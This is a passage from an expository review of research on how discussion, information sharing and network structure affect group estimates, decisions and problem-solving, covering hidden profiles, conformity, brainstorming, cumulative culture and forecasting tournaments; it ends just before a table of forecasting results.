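To compare errors across questions, the researchers divided them by the typical spread of the answers. On this scale, the average of the four members' separate initial guesses was wrong by 1.18, while the answer they agreed on after discussion was wrong by 0.72. The researchers had already discarded guesses very far from the rest, so a few absurd numbers don't explain the gap. Neither the most accurate nor the most confident members dominated the conversation, since each of them contributed only about a quarter of the messages.

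Ten trained raters then scored how far each conversation relied on combining the initial guesses and how far it relied on Fermi estimation. Groups that did more of one did much less of the other. Groups that relied more on Fermi estimation had smaller errors, although their members' initial guesses had been no better. But the correlation was only −0.20, so differences in strategy accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in error.

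To test whether the strategy itself improved estimates, the researchers ran a second study with 60 new groups. They randomly assigned half to break each question into parts and the other half to share and combine their initial guesses. The groups that broke questions into parts made smaller errors. Their answers were more accurate than 73 percent of their members' initial guesses, compared with 63 percent in the other groups.

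That is evidence of cause and effect, but not strong evidence. The difference in error was small and only just statistically significant, and the test treated several conversations from the same group as if they were independent. Every group received one of the two instructions, so the study doesn't show whether telling people to calculate works better than letting them talk as they like.

In a third study, all 160 participants learned to make Fermi estimates. Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Both halves became more accurate on the questions they worked through, but people in groups improved more. People in groups also used more phrases such as "too much" and "too little", and people whose conversations contained more of these phrases later made smaller errors. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that a calculation gives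 a group several intermediate guesses to check, and that other people notice mistakes the person calculating would miss.

Averaging could also explain the groups' advantage in the third study. The study compared individuals' final answers, and each person in a group had heard three other people's ideas about the number. Averaging those ideas with their own would have reduced their error even if nobody had corrected anyone's reasoning. A stricter test would compare each group's answer with the average of four people who had calculated separately. There was also no sign that working in a group taught people a more general skill. On the questions that neither half had worked through, people from the groups improved no more than those who had worked alone.

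### When talk beats an exchange of numbers

Discussion helped less in another large experiment. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) randomly assigned 4,000 people to 200 groups of 20, each answering one question. Half the groups talked in a chatroom for three minutes. The others spent the same time looking at one another's estimates and revising their own. The group's average became more accurate in 54 percent of the groups that talked and 45 percent of those that exchanged estimates, and neither figure is clearly different from chance. So the benefit of exchanging estimates that Becker found in 2017 isn't dependable. Groups still tended to improve when their more accurate members revised less than the others, but in many groups those members didn't revise less.

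Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue that the effect of discussion depends on how the initial guesses are distributed. They use φ for the share of people whose guesses are on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Suppose five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 320, which average 140. If the truth is 120, four of the five guesses are on its side of the average, so φ is 0.8. If the truth is 160, only one is, so φ is 0.2.

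Discussion can give one person far more influence than the rest, like the hub of a centralized network. If the most influential person is no more accurate than anyone else, φ is the chance that he will pull the average in the right direction. He could pull it past the truth, but people usually move only part of the way toward his estimate. In the chatrooms, the number of messages people sent was almost unrelated to their accuracy, yet groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member was on the same side of the average as the truth.

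The results fit this account fairly well. Discussion improved the group's average 69 percent of the time when φ was above one half, but only 40 percent of the time when it was below. In groups that exchanged numbers, φ made little difference. The direct comparison between the two formats is less clear. Discussion seemed to do better than exchanging numbers when φ was high, though chance could explain the gap. When φ was low, the new experiment showed no real difference. The evidence that exchanging numbers works better when φ is low comes from older experiments, which used different questions for each format.

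Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data on 2,885 people and found that centralization's effect depends on the initial estimates. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, found the same limit when they used algorithms to change who could see whose estimates. A group can't calculate φ without knowing the truth, but it may learn from similar past questions whether its average tends to be too high or too low.

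The Argentine groups may have gained so much more from talking because they were smaller, had more time and had to try to agree. The theory behind φ treats discussion as a process that determines how much influence each initial guess has, which suits a chatroom where 20 people have three minutes, or nine seconds each. Four people with five minutes have time to work out a new answer, which could be far from their most talkative member's first guess. But the experiments varied too many things at once to show which differences mattered.

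### Yes-or-no questions

Groups often need to make a decision instead of estimating a number. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) asked 60 groups of 20 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Everyone voted, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their own vote.

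| First vote | Groups | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | Average change in correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 33 | 27 | 0 | +9.3 points |
| Majority wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | −6.3 points |

The remaining groups in each row didn't change, and another group started evenly split. In one case, a 53 percent majority for the wrong answer grew to 74 percent.

Few people abandon an opinion that most others share, so most of those who switch come from the minority, and the majority grows. People who were right switched less often than people who were wrong, 13 percent compared with 21 percent. A difference like that can move the average of numerical estimates towards the truth, but in votes it was seldom enough to outweigh the influence of a wrong majority.

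Exchanging numbers before voting doesn't remove the problem. In one of the 2017 networks, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After they saw each other's answers, their average rose from 435 to 466, but the share who put the meal below 600 calories also rose, from 74 to 84 percent. A vote on whether the meal contained fewer than 600 would therefore have become less accurate, even though the average became more accurate. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith show that the majority should grow unless the threshold, here 600, lies between the group's initial median and its final average. When they applied this rule to older experiments, including one in which people had chatted freely, it correctly predicted about four in five outcomes.

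If exchange only enlarges the majority, a majority vote still gives the same decision. But a close vote is a reason to look for more evidence, and exchange can hide how close the vote would have been. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith therefore advise groups that have to vote to do so independently. If discussion is unavoidable, members can share facts without saying which answer they favour.

Their participants saw votes but not the reasons for them. When people discuss their reasons, a good argument can overturn a wrong majority, as it often did with the four-card problem. The three researchers accept this but expect it to be the exception, because studies of juries suggest that the initial majority usually prevails. They also tested questions of fact, so their results are only indirect evidence about forecasting teams, whose members can look for new information between votes.

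### Does confidence track knowledge?

A group benefits most when the people who know most have the most influence, but it first has to recognise them. Barbara Mellers and Ike Silver described an experiment on this problem in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online publication. People estimated quantities such as the diameter of Neptune, rated their confidence, talked in small groups for two or three minutes and then estimated again, without having to agree. The average improved on some questions and became much worse on others.

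Discussion was more likely to help when the members with the best initial guesses were also the most confident. Mellers and Silver call this match between confidence and accuracy collective confidence calibration. Only relative confidence matters, so a group of boastful people can be well calibrated if the most boastful member knows the most. They suggest that calibration helps because people who can't tell who is knowledgeable listen to whoever sounds surest. It helped predict which discussions would succeed even after they controlled for how much the group knew at the start. Confidence may be a poor guide on yes-or-no questions, where Becker, Guilbeault and Smith point out that more confident people are often less accurate.

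Talking made groups more confident about 90 percent of the time, but more accurate only 55 to 60 percent of the time. Participants expected discussion to help and afterwards said that it had. A group's impression that a meeting went well is therefore weak evidence that it did. Mellers suggests that members ask everyone in the group for an estimate and their reasons, and change their own estimates only if those reasons are convincing. At the time of the interview, she and Silver were still testing whether advice like this works.

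## Experiments in which discussion makes groups worse

Groups usually make the wrong choice in hidden profiles, which are decisions whose best option is clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Psychologists use them to test discussion in the situation where it should help most, when each member knows something the others don't.

Suppose Omar, Priya and Ruth are choosing an office for their firm, and every advantage in the table matters equally.

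| Who knows | Advantages of Canal Street | Advantages of Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Lower rent | Newer building, parking, good light, near the trains |
| Only Omar | Faster internet, flexible lease | |
| Only Priya | Less noise, larger meeting room | |
| Only Ruth | Lower heating bills, reliable landlord | |

Canal Street has seven advantages and Station Road has four. But each colleague knows only three of Canal Street's advantages and all four of Station Road's, so all three would vote for the worse office. No way of combining their votes can correct this, because nobody votes for Canal Street. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a similar example about a criminal suspect, in which weighting the votes by confidence also produces the wrong verdict. The colleagues can find the better office only by telling each other what they know.

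### The best candidate loses

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 American students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. The students read about the candidates, handed back the descriptions, and then discussed the choice in groups of four.

In some groups, every member had read everything. In the rest, each member had read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, although the members together had read all eight. The researchers divided the facts about B and C so that members of some of these groups would mostly favour B, and members of others would split between B and C.

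| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part, mostly favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion mostly increased support for whichever candidate was already ahead. In 47 groups one candidate started with more supporters than any other, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each happened to include at least two members who had preferred him from the start. The failure occurred even though the researchers had told everyone that other members might have different information.

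Discussion did these groups little harm compared with a vote, though. About a quarter of the partly informed students preferred A before they talked, and about a fifth of their groups chose him afterward. A vote without discussion would usually have gone against him too. The experiment therefore shows that discussion failed to bring about a possible improvement, rather than that it made a good judgment worse.

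Later experiments found the same pattern. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided than when every member had them all. Meta-analyses usually express such comparisons as odds. If 80 percent of fully informed groups choose correctly, their odds are 4 to 1. Odds eight times lower are 1 to 2, so about 33 percent of groups with divided facts would.

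Real committees may do better than these experimental groups. Researchers build hidden profiles so that everyone's first impression is misleading, and nobody knows how often real decisions have that structure. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* also warns that laboratory groups generally receive more information than they would have in real life. In *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) conclude from other research that discussion in small groups makes excellent use of members' knowledge when there is no time pressure.

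### Why the facts stay hidden

A fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each colleague mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, compared with 0.3 for a fact known to only one. On average, Omar would hear 1.2 of the four advantages of Canal Street that only Priya or Ruth knows. He would finish with 4.2 advantages for Canal Street against 4 for Station Road, barely enough to change his mind.

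People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that such facts come to mind more easily and that people feel expected to argue for their own choice. If this tendency halves the chance that anyone mentions an advantage of Canal Street, Omar finishes with only 3.6 and still prefers Station Road.

Group members also give more weight to shared facts once someone has mentioned them, because others can confirm them. Everyone knows that Station Road has parking, but only Ruth can vouch for the landlord at Canal Street. People also find a fact more convincing when it fits their first preference. In 2003 Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who had formed a preference from part of the facts often kept it even after they read the rest, so a group can pool everything its members know and still choose badly.

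Repetition can distort a judgment even without a group. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played 84 people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had three good points and three bad ones, but the recording repeated the good ones, so listeners heard seven favourable remarks and three unfavourable ones. They rated him 56 out of 100 on average, against 46 among people who received the same points without repetition. Listeners whom the researchers had warned to ignore repetition rated him even higher, at 60.

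Talking for longer does not reliably improve a group's decisions. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, in which groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how much they discussed the facts they all knew.

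### Agreeing aloud

People can also withhold what they know because everyone else seems to disagree. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant answered aloud after several others, who were secretly working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all named the same wrong line. Participants repeated the wrong answer on 37 percent of those trials, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the participants never gave the group's wrong answer.

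Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people and published the results in 2023. The error rate was 33 percent, or 25 percent when people earned money for correct answers. In a version about political statements, 38 percent of answers conformed to the majority's.

These experiments show that people will say things they can see are false. They don't show that discussion misleads people, because the participants neither heard a reason for the wrong answer nor had a chance to ask for one. In a real meeting, this behavior would make a majority look larger than it is. But Asch also found that errors fell by about three quarters when one other person gave the right answer. This supports Mill's view that a lone dissenter is worth hearing, since she may free others to say what they think.

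People may also follow a majority because they think it is probably right. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt created information cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each student saw one ball drawn from that urn, which pointed to the correct urn two times in three, the same odds as in the restaurant example. Students also heard the earlier guesses, but not what the earlier students had seen. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

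Real people copy less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker analysed 13 experiments of this kind in 2010 and found that people typically went against their own evidence only when the odds were more than two to one that it was wrong. Sticking to their own evidence cost them money, but it also let later players infer something about what they had seen. The game shows little about ordinary discussion, because the students couldn't tell one another which ball they had drawn.

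### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of such failures in 1972. He argued that members of close-knit groups under pressure suppress their doubts to preserve unanimity, especially when the leader has made his own view clear. He called this groupthink. His examples included President Kennedy's advisers before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

The evidence for the full theory of groupthink is weak. Much of it comes from case studies of famous disasters, which are vulnerable to what Lumen Learning calls outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made a similar criticism in a 1993 review. In laboratory tests, leaders who push their own view tend to narrow the discussion, but close-knit groups don't consistently decide worse than others. Individual parts of the theory, such as the silence of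 doubters, have better support, but they don't require a close-knit group, since Asch's participants were mostly strangers.

### Waiting to speak

Brainstorming experiments provide clearer evidence of a loss, because they compare groups with the same number of people working separately. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that people could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments in 1987. In 18 of them, groups produced fewer ideas than people working alone, even though the researchers merged the separate lists and removed duplicates. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

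Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments to find the cause of the loss. Laziness and fear of criticism explained little of it, while waiting for a turn was enough to cause most of it. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when someone else was speaking, and could speak only when nobody else was. Even when they couldn't hear one another, they produced only about half as many ideas as people who could speak at any time.

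Any meeting in which one person speaks at a time has this problem. But these experiments count ideas, and a group may still be useful for judging or improving them. The online groups that solved the four-card problem did so partly by questioning one another, which people can't do when they work alone and have their lists merged afterward.

### When sharing results creates a bias

Waiting, conformity and silence are faults in the exchange itself. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, studied whether an exchange without them could still mislead a group. In their simulated job market, ten managers repeatedly hire from ten groups of applicants. After each hire, the manager learns whether it succeeded. Some managers see only their own results, while others see everyone's.

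In one version, one group of applicants was better than the rest, and sharing results helped managers find it. In the other, all ten groups were equally good, but managers who shared results still concentrated their hires on a few groups. Gao and Bai ran both versions with simulated managers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, copies of the AI model GPT-4o, and 2,000 people recruited online and paid bonuses for successful hires.

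| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing, one group better | Effect of sharing, all groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian simulations | 1,000 | 2% | A few groups got over half of all hires |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 5% | One group got about 80% of hires |
| People | 50 | 17% | One group got most final-round hires in 78% of trials |

Sharing results makes managers agree quickly, which helps when one group really is better but can mislead them when all groups are equally good. Suppose every group succeeds half the time, and a manager initially considers every possible success rate equally likely. One successful hire from the blue group raises her estimate for blue to 2/3, and one failure from the red group lowers her estimate for red to 1/3. If ten managers work separately, chance will lead them to favour different colours. If they share results, they all see the same early luck, favour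 the same colours and hire too few people from the other groups to discover their mistake.

A later version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern. The mechanism resembles the Zollman effect, since honest evidence leads people to stop collecting more. But when all the groups are equally good, favouring one harms the applicants who are overlooked, not the managers.

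Gao and Bai measure inequality across all ten managers' hires together, so managers who each favoured a different colour would look unbiased as a group. Some human participants also said they had simply followed others' choices, so rational learning may explain only part of the human result, although it is enough to produce a bias in the Bayesian simulations. More exploratory ways of choosing and more optimistic starting beliefs reduced that bias but did not remove it.

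### Remedies

Disagreement before discussion is one of the better-tested remedies for hidden profiles. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job applicants. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong applicant hardly ever chose the best one, while groups whose members began with different preferences chose the best one more often, even when every member was wrong, and most often when one member already favoured the best applicant. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in the groups they tried to split between B and C, but only 17 of those groups reached a decision, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

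Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that groups need to discuss and process information more intensively and with less bias. A group without real dissent can appoint a devil's advocate. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The improvement in decisions may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

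It also helps if every member knows who has which information. In 1995 Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum gave groups a murder mystery and, in some groups, told everyone which member had extra clues about which suspect. These groups discussed more of the clues that only one member had, and identified the murderer more often. Telling each member privately about her own expertise wasn't enough, perhaps because the others then had no reason to ask her.

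How a group understands its task also matters. In an earlier study, Stasser and Stewart told some groups that their clues were sufficient to identify the murderer, and others that they would have to judge who was most likely. When the clues were divided among members, about two thirds of the groups that expected a correct answer found it, compared with about a third of the others. In *Manipulating a synchronous or separatist group orientation to improve performance*, groups that valued uniqueness also solved a hidden profile more often. A chair might therefore ask what would show that an option is right before asking whether everyone can accept it.

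Writing things down before the meeting helps with several of these failures. In a 1955 variation on Asch's experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who first wrote down their own judgments conformed much less. In brainstorming, people who write their ideas separately don't have to wait their turn to speak. For hidden profiles, *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* cites evidence that people mention more of what only they know if they are asked to recall the relevant facts beforehand.

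Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that groups whose members learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. Omar, Priya and Ruth would therefore do better to list everything they know about each office and read out the lists before anyone names a favourite.

It may also help if members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that when everyone had the same clues to a mystery, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When the critical clues were divided, groups in which at least two of the three members knew each other did better. The strangers had mainly combined their opinions, while the groups with acquaintances had pooled their information.

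## Experiments on how densely a group should be connected

In a hidden profile, the members together already have all the facts they need and only have to share them. In other problems, the group has to find a solution that nobody has yet, and fast communication can hurt the search. If one engineer's decent design reaches the whole team early, everyone may start improving it, and nobody tries the odd idea that would have worked better. If the engineers seldom talk, they try more ideas, but some of them waste weeks on a design that a colleague has already surpassed. Researchers call this a trade-off between exploitation (using good solutions already found) and exploration (looking for new ones). The Zollman effect is an example with only two treatments to choose from.

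The studies describe a group as a network, in which a link between two members means that one can see the other's work. A network is dense if it contains many of the possible links. It is efficient if news can travel from one member to another in few steps. Adding links usually makes a network more efficient, but two networks with the same number of links can differ in efficiency.

### A simulated search

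In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of 100 problem-solvers. Each solution was a row of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a million combinations. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so changing one could make others less valuable. Many mediocre solutions therefore couldn't be improved by changing a single choice.

In each turn, a solver compared its solution with those of its contacts. If any were better, it copied the best one exactly. Otherwise it changed one of its own 20 choices at random and kept the change if it helped. A good solution reached everyone in one turn when all the solvers were connected to each other, but it could take 99 turns to get from one end to the other when they were arranged in a line and connected only to their immediate neighbours.

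The fully connected group was ahead at first, but its members soon all had the same solution and got stuck on it. The group connected in a line improved more slowly but finished with better solutions, because different parts of the line were still working on different ideas when the fully connected group had stopped improving. On simple problems without dead ends, the line had no advantage.

### Experiments with people

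Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone tested people on a similar problem in 2008. Students in groups of about a dozen guessed numbers between 0 and 100, and a hidden curve determined how many points each guess earned. They could see their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with more long-range links did better when the problem needed little exploration, such as when the curve had a single peak. Networks with tight local clusters did better when lower peaks could distract the group from the highest one. These results broadly agree with the simulation.

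A larger experiment, reported in *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), contradicted this result. It consisted of 256 online games, in which 16 players had 15 rounds to search a map for the highest payoffs. The games used eight different networks, described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Every player saw the choices and scores of exactly three others, but the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps, depending on the network. Groups with shorter distances earned more, even on a map that should have favoured slow communication. Because every player had three contacts, the result concerns how fast information spreads and doesn't show that people should have more contacts.

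In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to find better statistical models. Groups with less efficient networks, which spread information more slowly, again found better solutions.

### Why the results differ

The tasks differed in how people could use one another's solutions. The data scientists, like Lazer and Friedman's solvers, could only improve their own solution in small steps or replace it entirely with a copy of someone else's. Players searching a map could choose a spot near a neighbour's good one, using the neighbour's discovery while still exploring new ground. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts attributed their result to this partial, imprecise copying. Their players also earned points in every round, which rewarded finding a good spot early, and efficient networks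 had been ahead early in Lazer and Friedman's simulation too.

How people copy each other also matters. In a 2016 simulation study, *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic found that slow networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, while fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts.

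Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, add a kind of communication that is closer to discussion. Each of their 16 simulated solvers has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some possible improvements that others miss. A solver can copy its best-performing contact, or it can collaborate by asking its contacts what improvements they would see in its position. Solvers that only copied did better when connected in a line than in a fully connected network, while the reverse was true for solvers that only collaborated.

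On hard problems, copying raised the average solution but also made the group's best solution worse than if the same solvers had worked separately. Collaboration improved the best solution compared with separate work. If people behave like the model's solvers, a team looking for one breakthrough should ask for advice more often than it copies finished work. Akçakır and colleagues suggest collaborating first and copying later, so that everyone eventually benefits from the best discovery. Their model can't fully explain Mason and Watts's result, however, because the players in that experiment saw only locations and scores and couldn't ask for advice.

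Starting from different places may matter more than the network. He and colleagues repeated the map search in 2026 with groups of 16 copies of an AI language model. By default, the copies tended to begin near the centre of the map, and the network made no clear difference. With one added sentence instructing them to choose their first location at random, groups in more efficient networks did better. Adding that sentence also raised the groups' scores by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

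Sparse networks can also make it harder for a group to agree on what its evidence shows. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), people shared a goal but received noisy information only locally. Fewer groups agreed on the correct action when networks were larger, local links were fewer and information was unevenly spread. The separation that protects a promising new idea also let small pockets of people hold on to wrong beliefs.

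### Taking breaks from each other

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested whether groups could combine the advantages of contact and separation by alternating between them. They put people in groups of three and asked each person to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts at each map, with up to 50 seconds per attempt. Members of some groups saw one another's latest routes in every round, while others saw them in every third round or never.

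| Saw the others' routes | Trials in which someone found the shortest route | Different routes tried by the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

People with constant contact tried fewer routes and found the shortest one less often than people with intermittent contact. The small difference between intermittent contact and no contact could be chance. But contact clearly improved the average route, which was about as good with intermittent contact as with constant contact, and roughly 40 percent further from the shortest possible length without any.

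People with poor routes benefited because they could copy better ones. But the person with the best route in the group also improved most when contact resumed after a break, although everyone else's route was worse. A route that is worse overall can still contain a correct stretch that the best route lacks. After two rounds apart, the others had tried more varied routes, so the person with the best route had more such stretches to borrow. Mill similarly argued that a mostly mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth.

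Bernstein and colleagues also ran trials in which people could reload their own best route with one click. People tried fewer new routes in these trials, and the three kinds of group found the shortest route almost equally often, in 38 to 39 percent of trials. People can therefore stop exploring because their own good solution is always available, as well as because they see other people's solutions.

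The participants saw routes and their lengths but couldn't talk, so the experiment doesn't show how often a committee should meet. Bernstein and colleagues expect breaks to help less on simple problems, which need little exploration, and on problems so irregular that part of one person's solution is useless in another's.

### The collective brain

These experiments last minutes, but most of what people know took generations to accumulate. The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2016 that a society works as a "collective brain". Inventors mostly recombine and improve ideas they learned from others, or notice the value of a lucky accident. On this view, the rate of innovation depends less on rare geniuses than on how many people can learn from one another, how accurately they learn and how much their ideas vary.

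Muthukrishna and Henrich also argue that the collective brain makes its members more capable. Someone who grew up with number words and written arithmetic can solve problems that an equally gifted person without them can't. This affects individual thinking far more than one could expect from a single conversation, but it comes from learning in general, including learning without questioning, and not only from free debate.

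Muthukrishna and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2013. Students learned to recreate a picture with image-editing software and then left instructions for the next generation of students. Over ten generations, skill improved when each student could learn from five predecessors, but not when each had only one.

Seeing more people's answers may not have the same effect as learning their methods. In *Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks*, Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues (2014) gave connected groups puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem. People in well-connected networks copied correct answers from their neighbours but did no better on the next puzzle. In Trouche's experiments, by contrast, people who had heard the arguments often solved new problems of the same kind.

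Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in 2013. People in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 played a computer game in which they made a simple tool, an arrowhead, and a complicated one, a fishing net. Each player first saw how to make both and could later learn from the rest of the group. Larger groups lost less of this knowledge, improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep making both. But in 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no advantage for larger groups in building paper aeroplanes. Their groups were very small, and a paper aeroplane may be too simple for anyone to need several teachers.

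A group's size and how densely it is connected can have opposite effects. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) compared groups of six whose members could always see each other's solutions with groups whose members saw only the solutions of a smaller subset. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students looked for a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients, and the best treatments required two separate intermediate discoveries. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that the success rate for the most complex remedies was zero with full connection and 58 percent with partial connection.

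Members of a fully connected group tended to follow whichever line of discovery did well first, so the group never had both halves of the best cure. The task was designed to reward pursuing two lines, and the 144 students formed only 24 groups, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other problems. Complete isolation wouldn't have worked either, since someone had to combine the two discoveries. Derex, Perreault and Boyd conclude in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that knowledge accumulates fastest when a population is divided to an intermediate degree.

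### Tasmania's lost tools

The best-known historical case for the collective brain is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but the Tasmanians had stopped doing both by then. Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

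In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or a useful mistake. A larger population produces more attempts, so someone is more likely to equal or surpass the old expert and become the next generation's teacher. In a small population, the best copy may still be worse than the original, and the skill then declines a little in each generation, even if nobody becomes less intelligent.

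The change in average skill per generation is:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, β measures how much the copies vary, and N is the number of people who can learn from one another. Suppose α is 9 times β for a difficult skill and 7 times β for an easier one. The difficult skill then survives only if N is at least about 4,550, and the easier one only if N is at least about 620, so a population of 4,000 would lose the difficult skill but keep the easier one. Dividing a large population into isolated groups would have the same effect as shrinking it.

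In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that Henrich's model and a similar one by Adam Powell and colleagues work only under implausible conditions. In Henrich's model, learners can find and copy the best expert in the whole population. If children learn mainly from their parents, as they do in many hunter-gatherer societies, a larger population doesn't give them a better teacher. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that evidence from archaeology and living societies conflicts with the models, including, as Leiden University (2016) notes, evidence from Tasmania itself. Henrich and eight co-authors defended the approach later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*.

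Tasmania can't settle the dispute, because it is a single case and other things besides its isolation changed over those millennia. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing because other food yielded more for the same effort. If so, they chose to abandon the skill rather than losing it through poor copying. Comparing many societies is a better test. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that, among ten island societies in Oceania, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, however, Mark Collard and others have found that the risk of food shortages predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does.

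## Field trials of forecasting teams and citizen deliberation

Forecasting tournaments test discussion over months on questions that nobody can answer yet, whereas laboratory groups usually work for minutes or hours on problems whose answers the researchers already know. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe these tournaments in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities on which topics. A team whose discussion leads it to a wrong forecast gets a bad score once the outcome is known.

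### Scoring a forecast

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. One tournament question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Suppose a forecaster put 90 percent on yes and 10 percent on no. The outcome that occurs counts as 1 and the other as 0. Berlusconi resigned in November 2011, so the score is:

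(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If he had stayed, the score would have been (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 90 percent can expect to score 0.18 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

### The Good Judgment Project

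In 2011 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, which had built a randomized experiment into its entry, won in both of the first two years. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

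In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to one of three conditions. Some forecast alone, and others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. The rest joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share news, forecasts and reasons, and criticise each other's thinking. Within each condition, a third of the volunteers had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to beware of overconfidence. Another third learned to imagine alternative scenarios, and the rest had no training.

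The table gives average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, so lower numbers are better.

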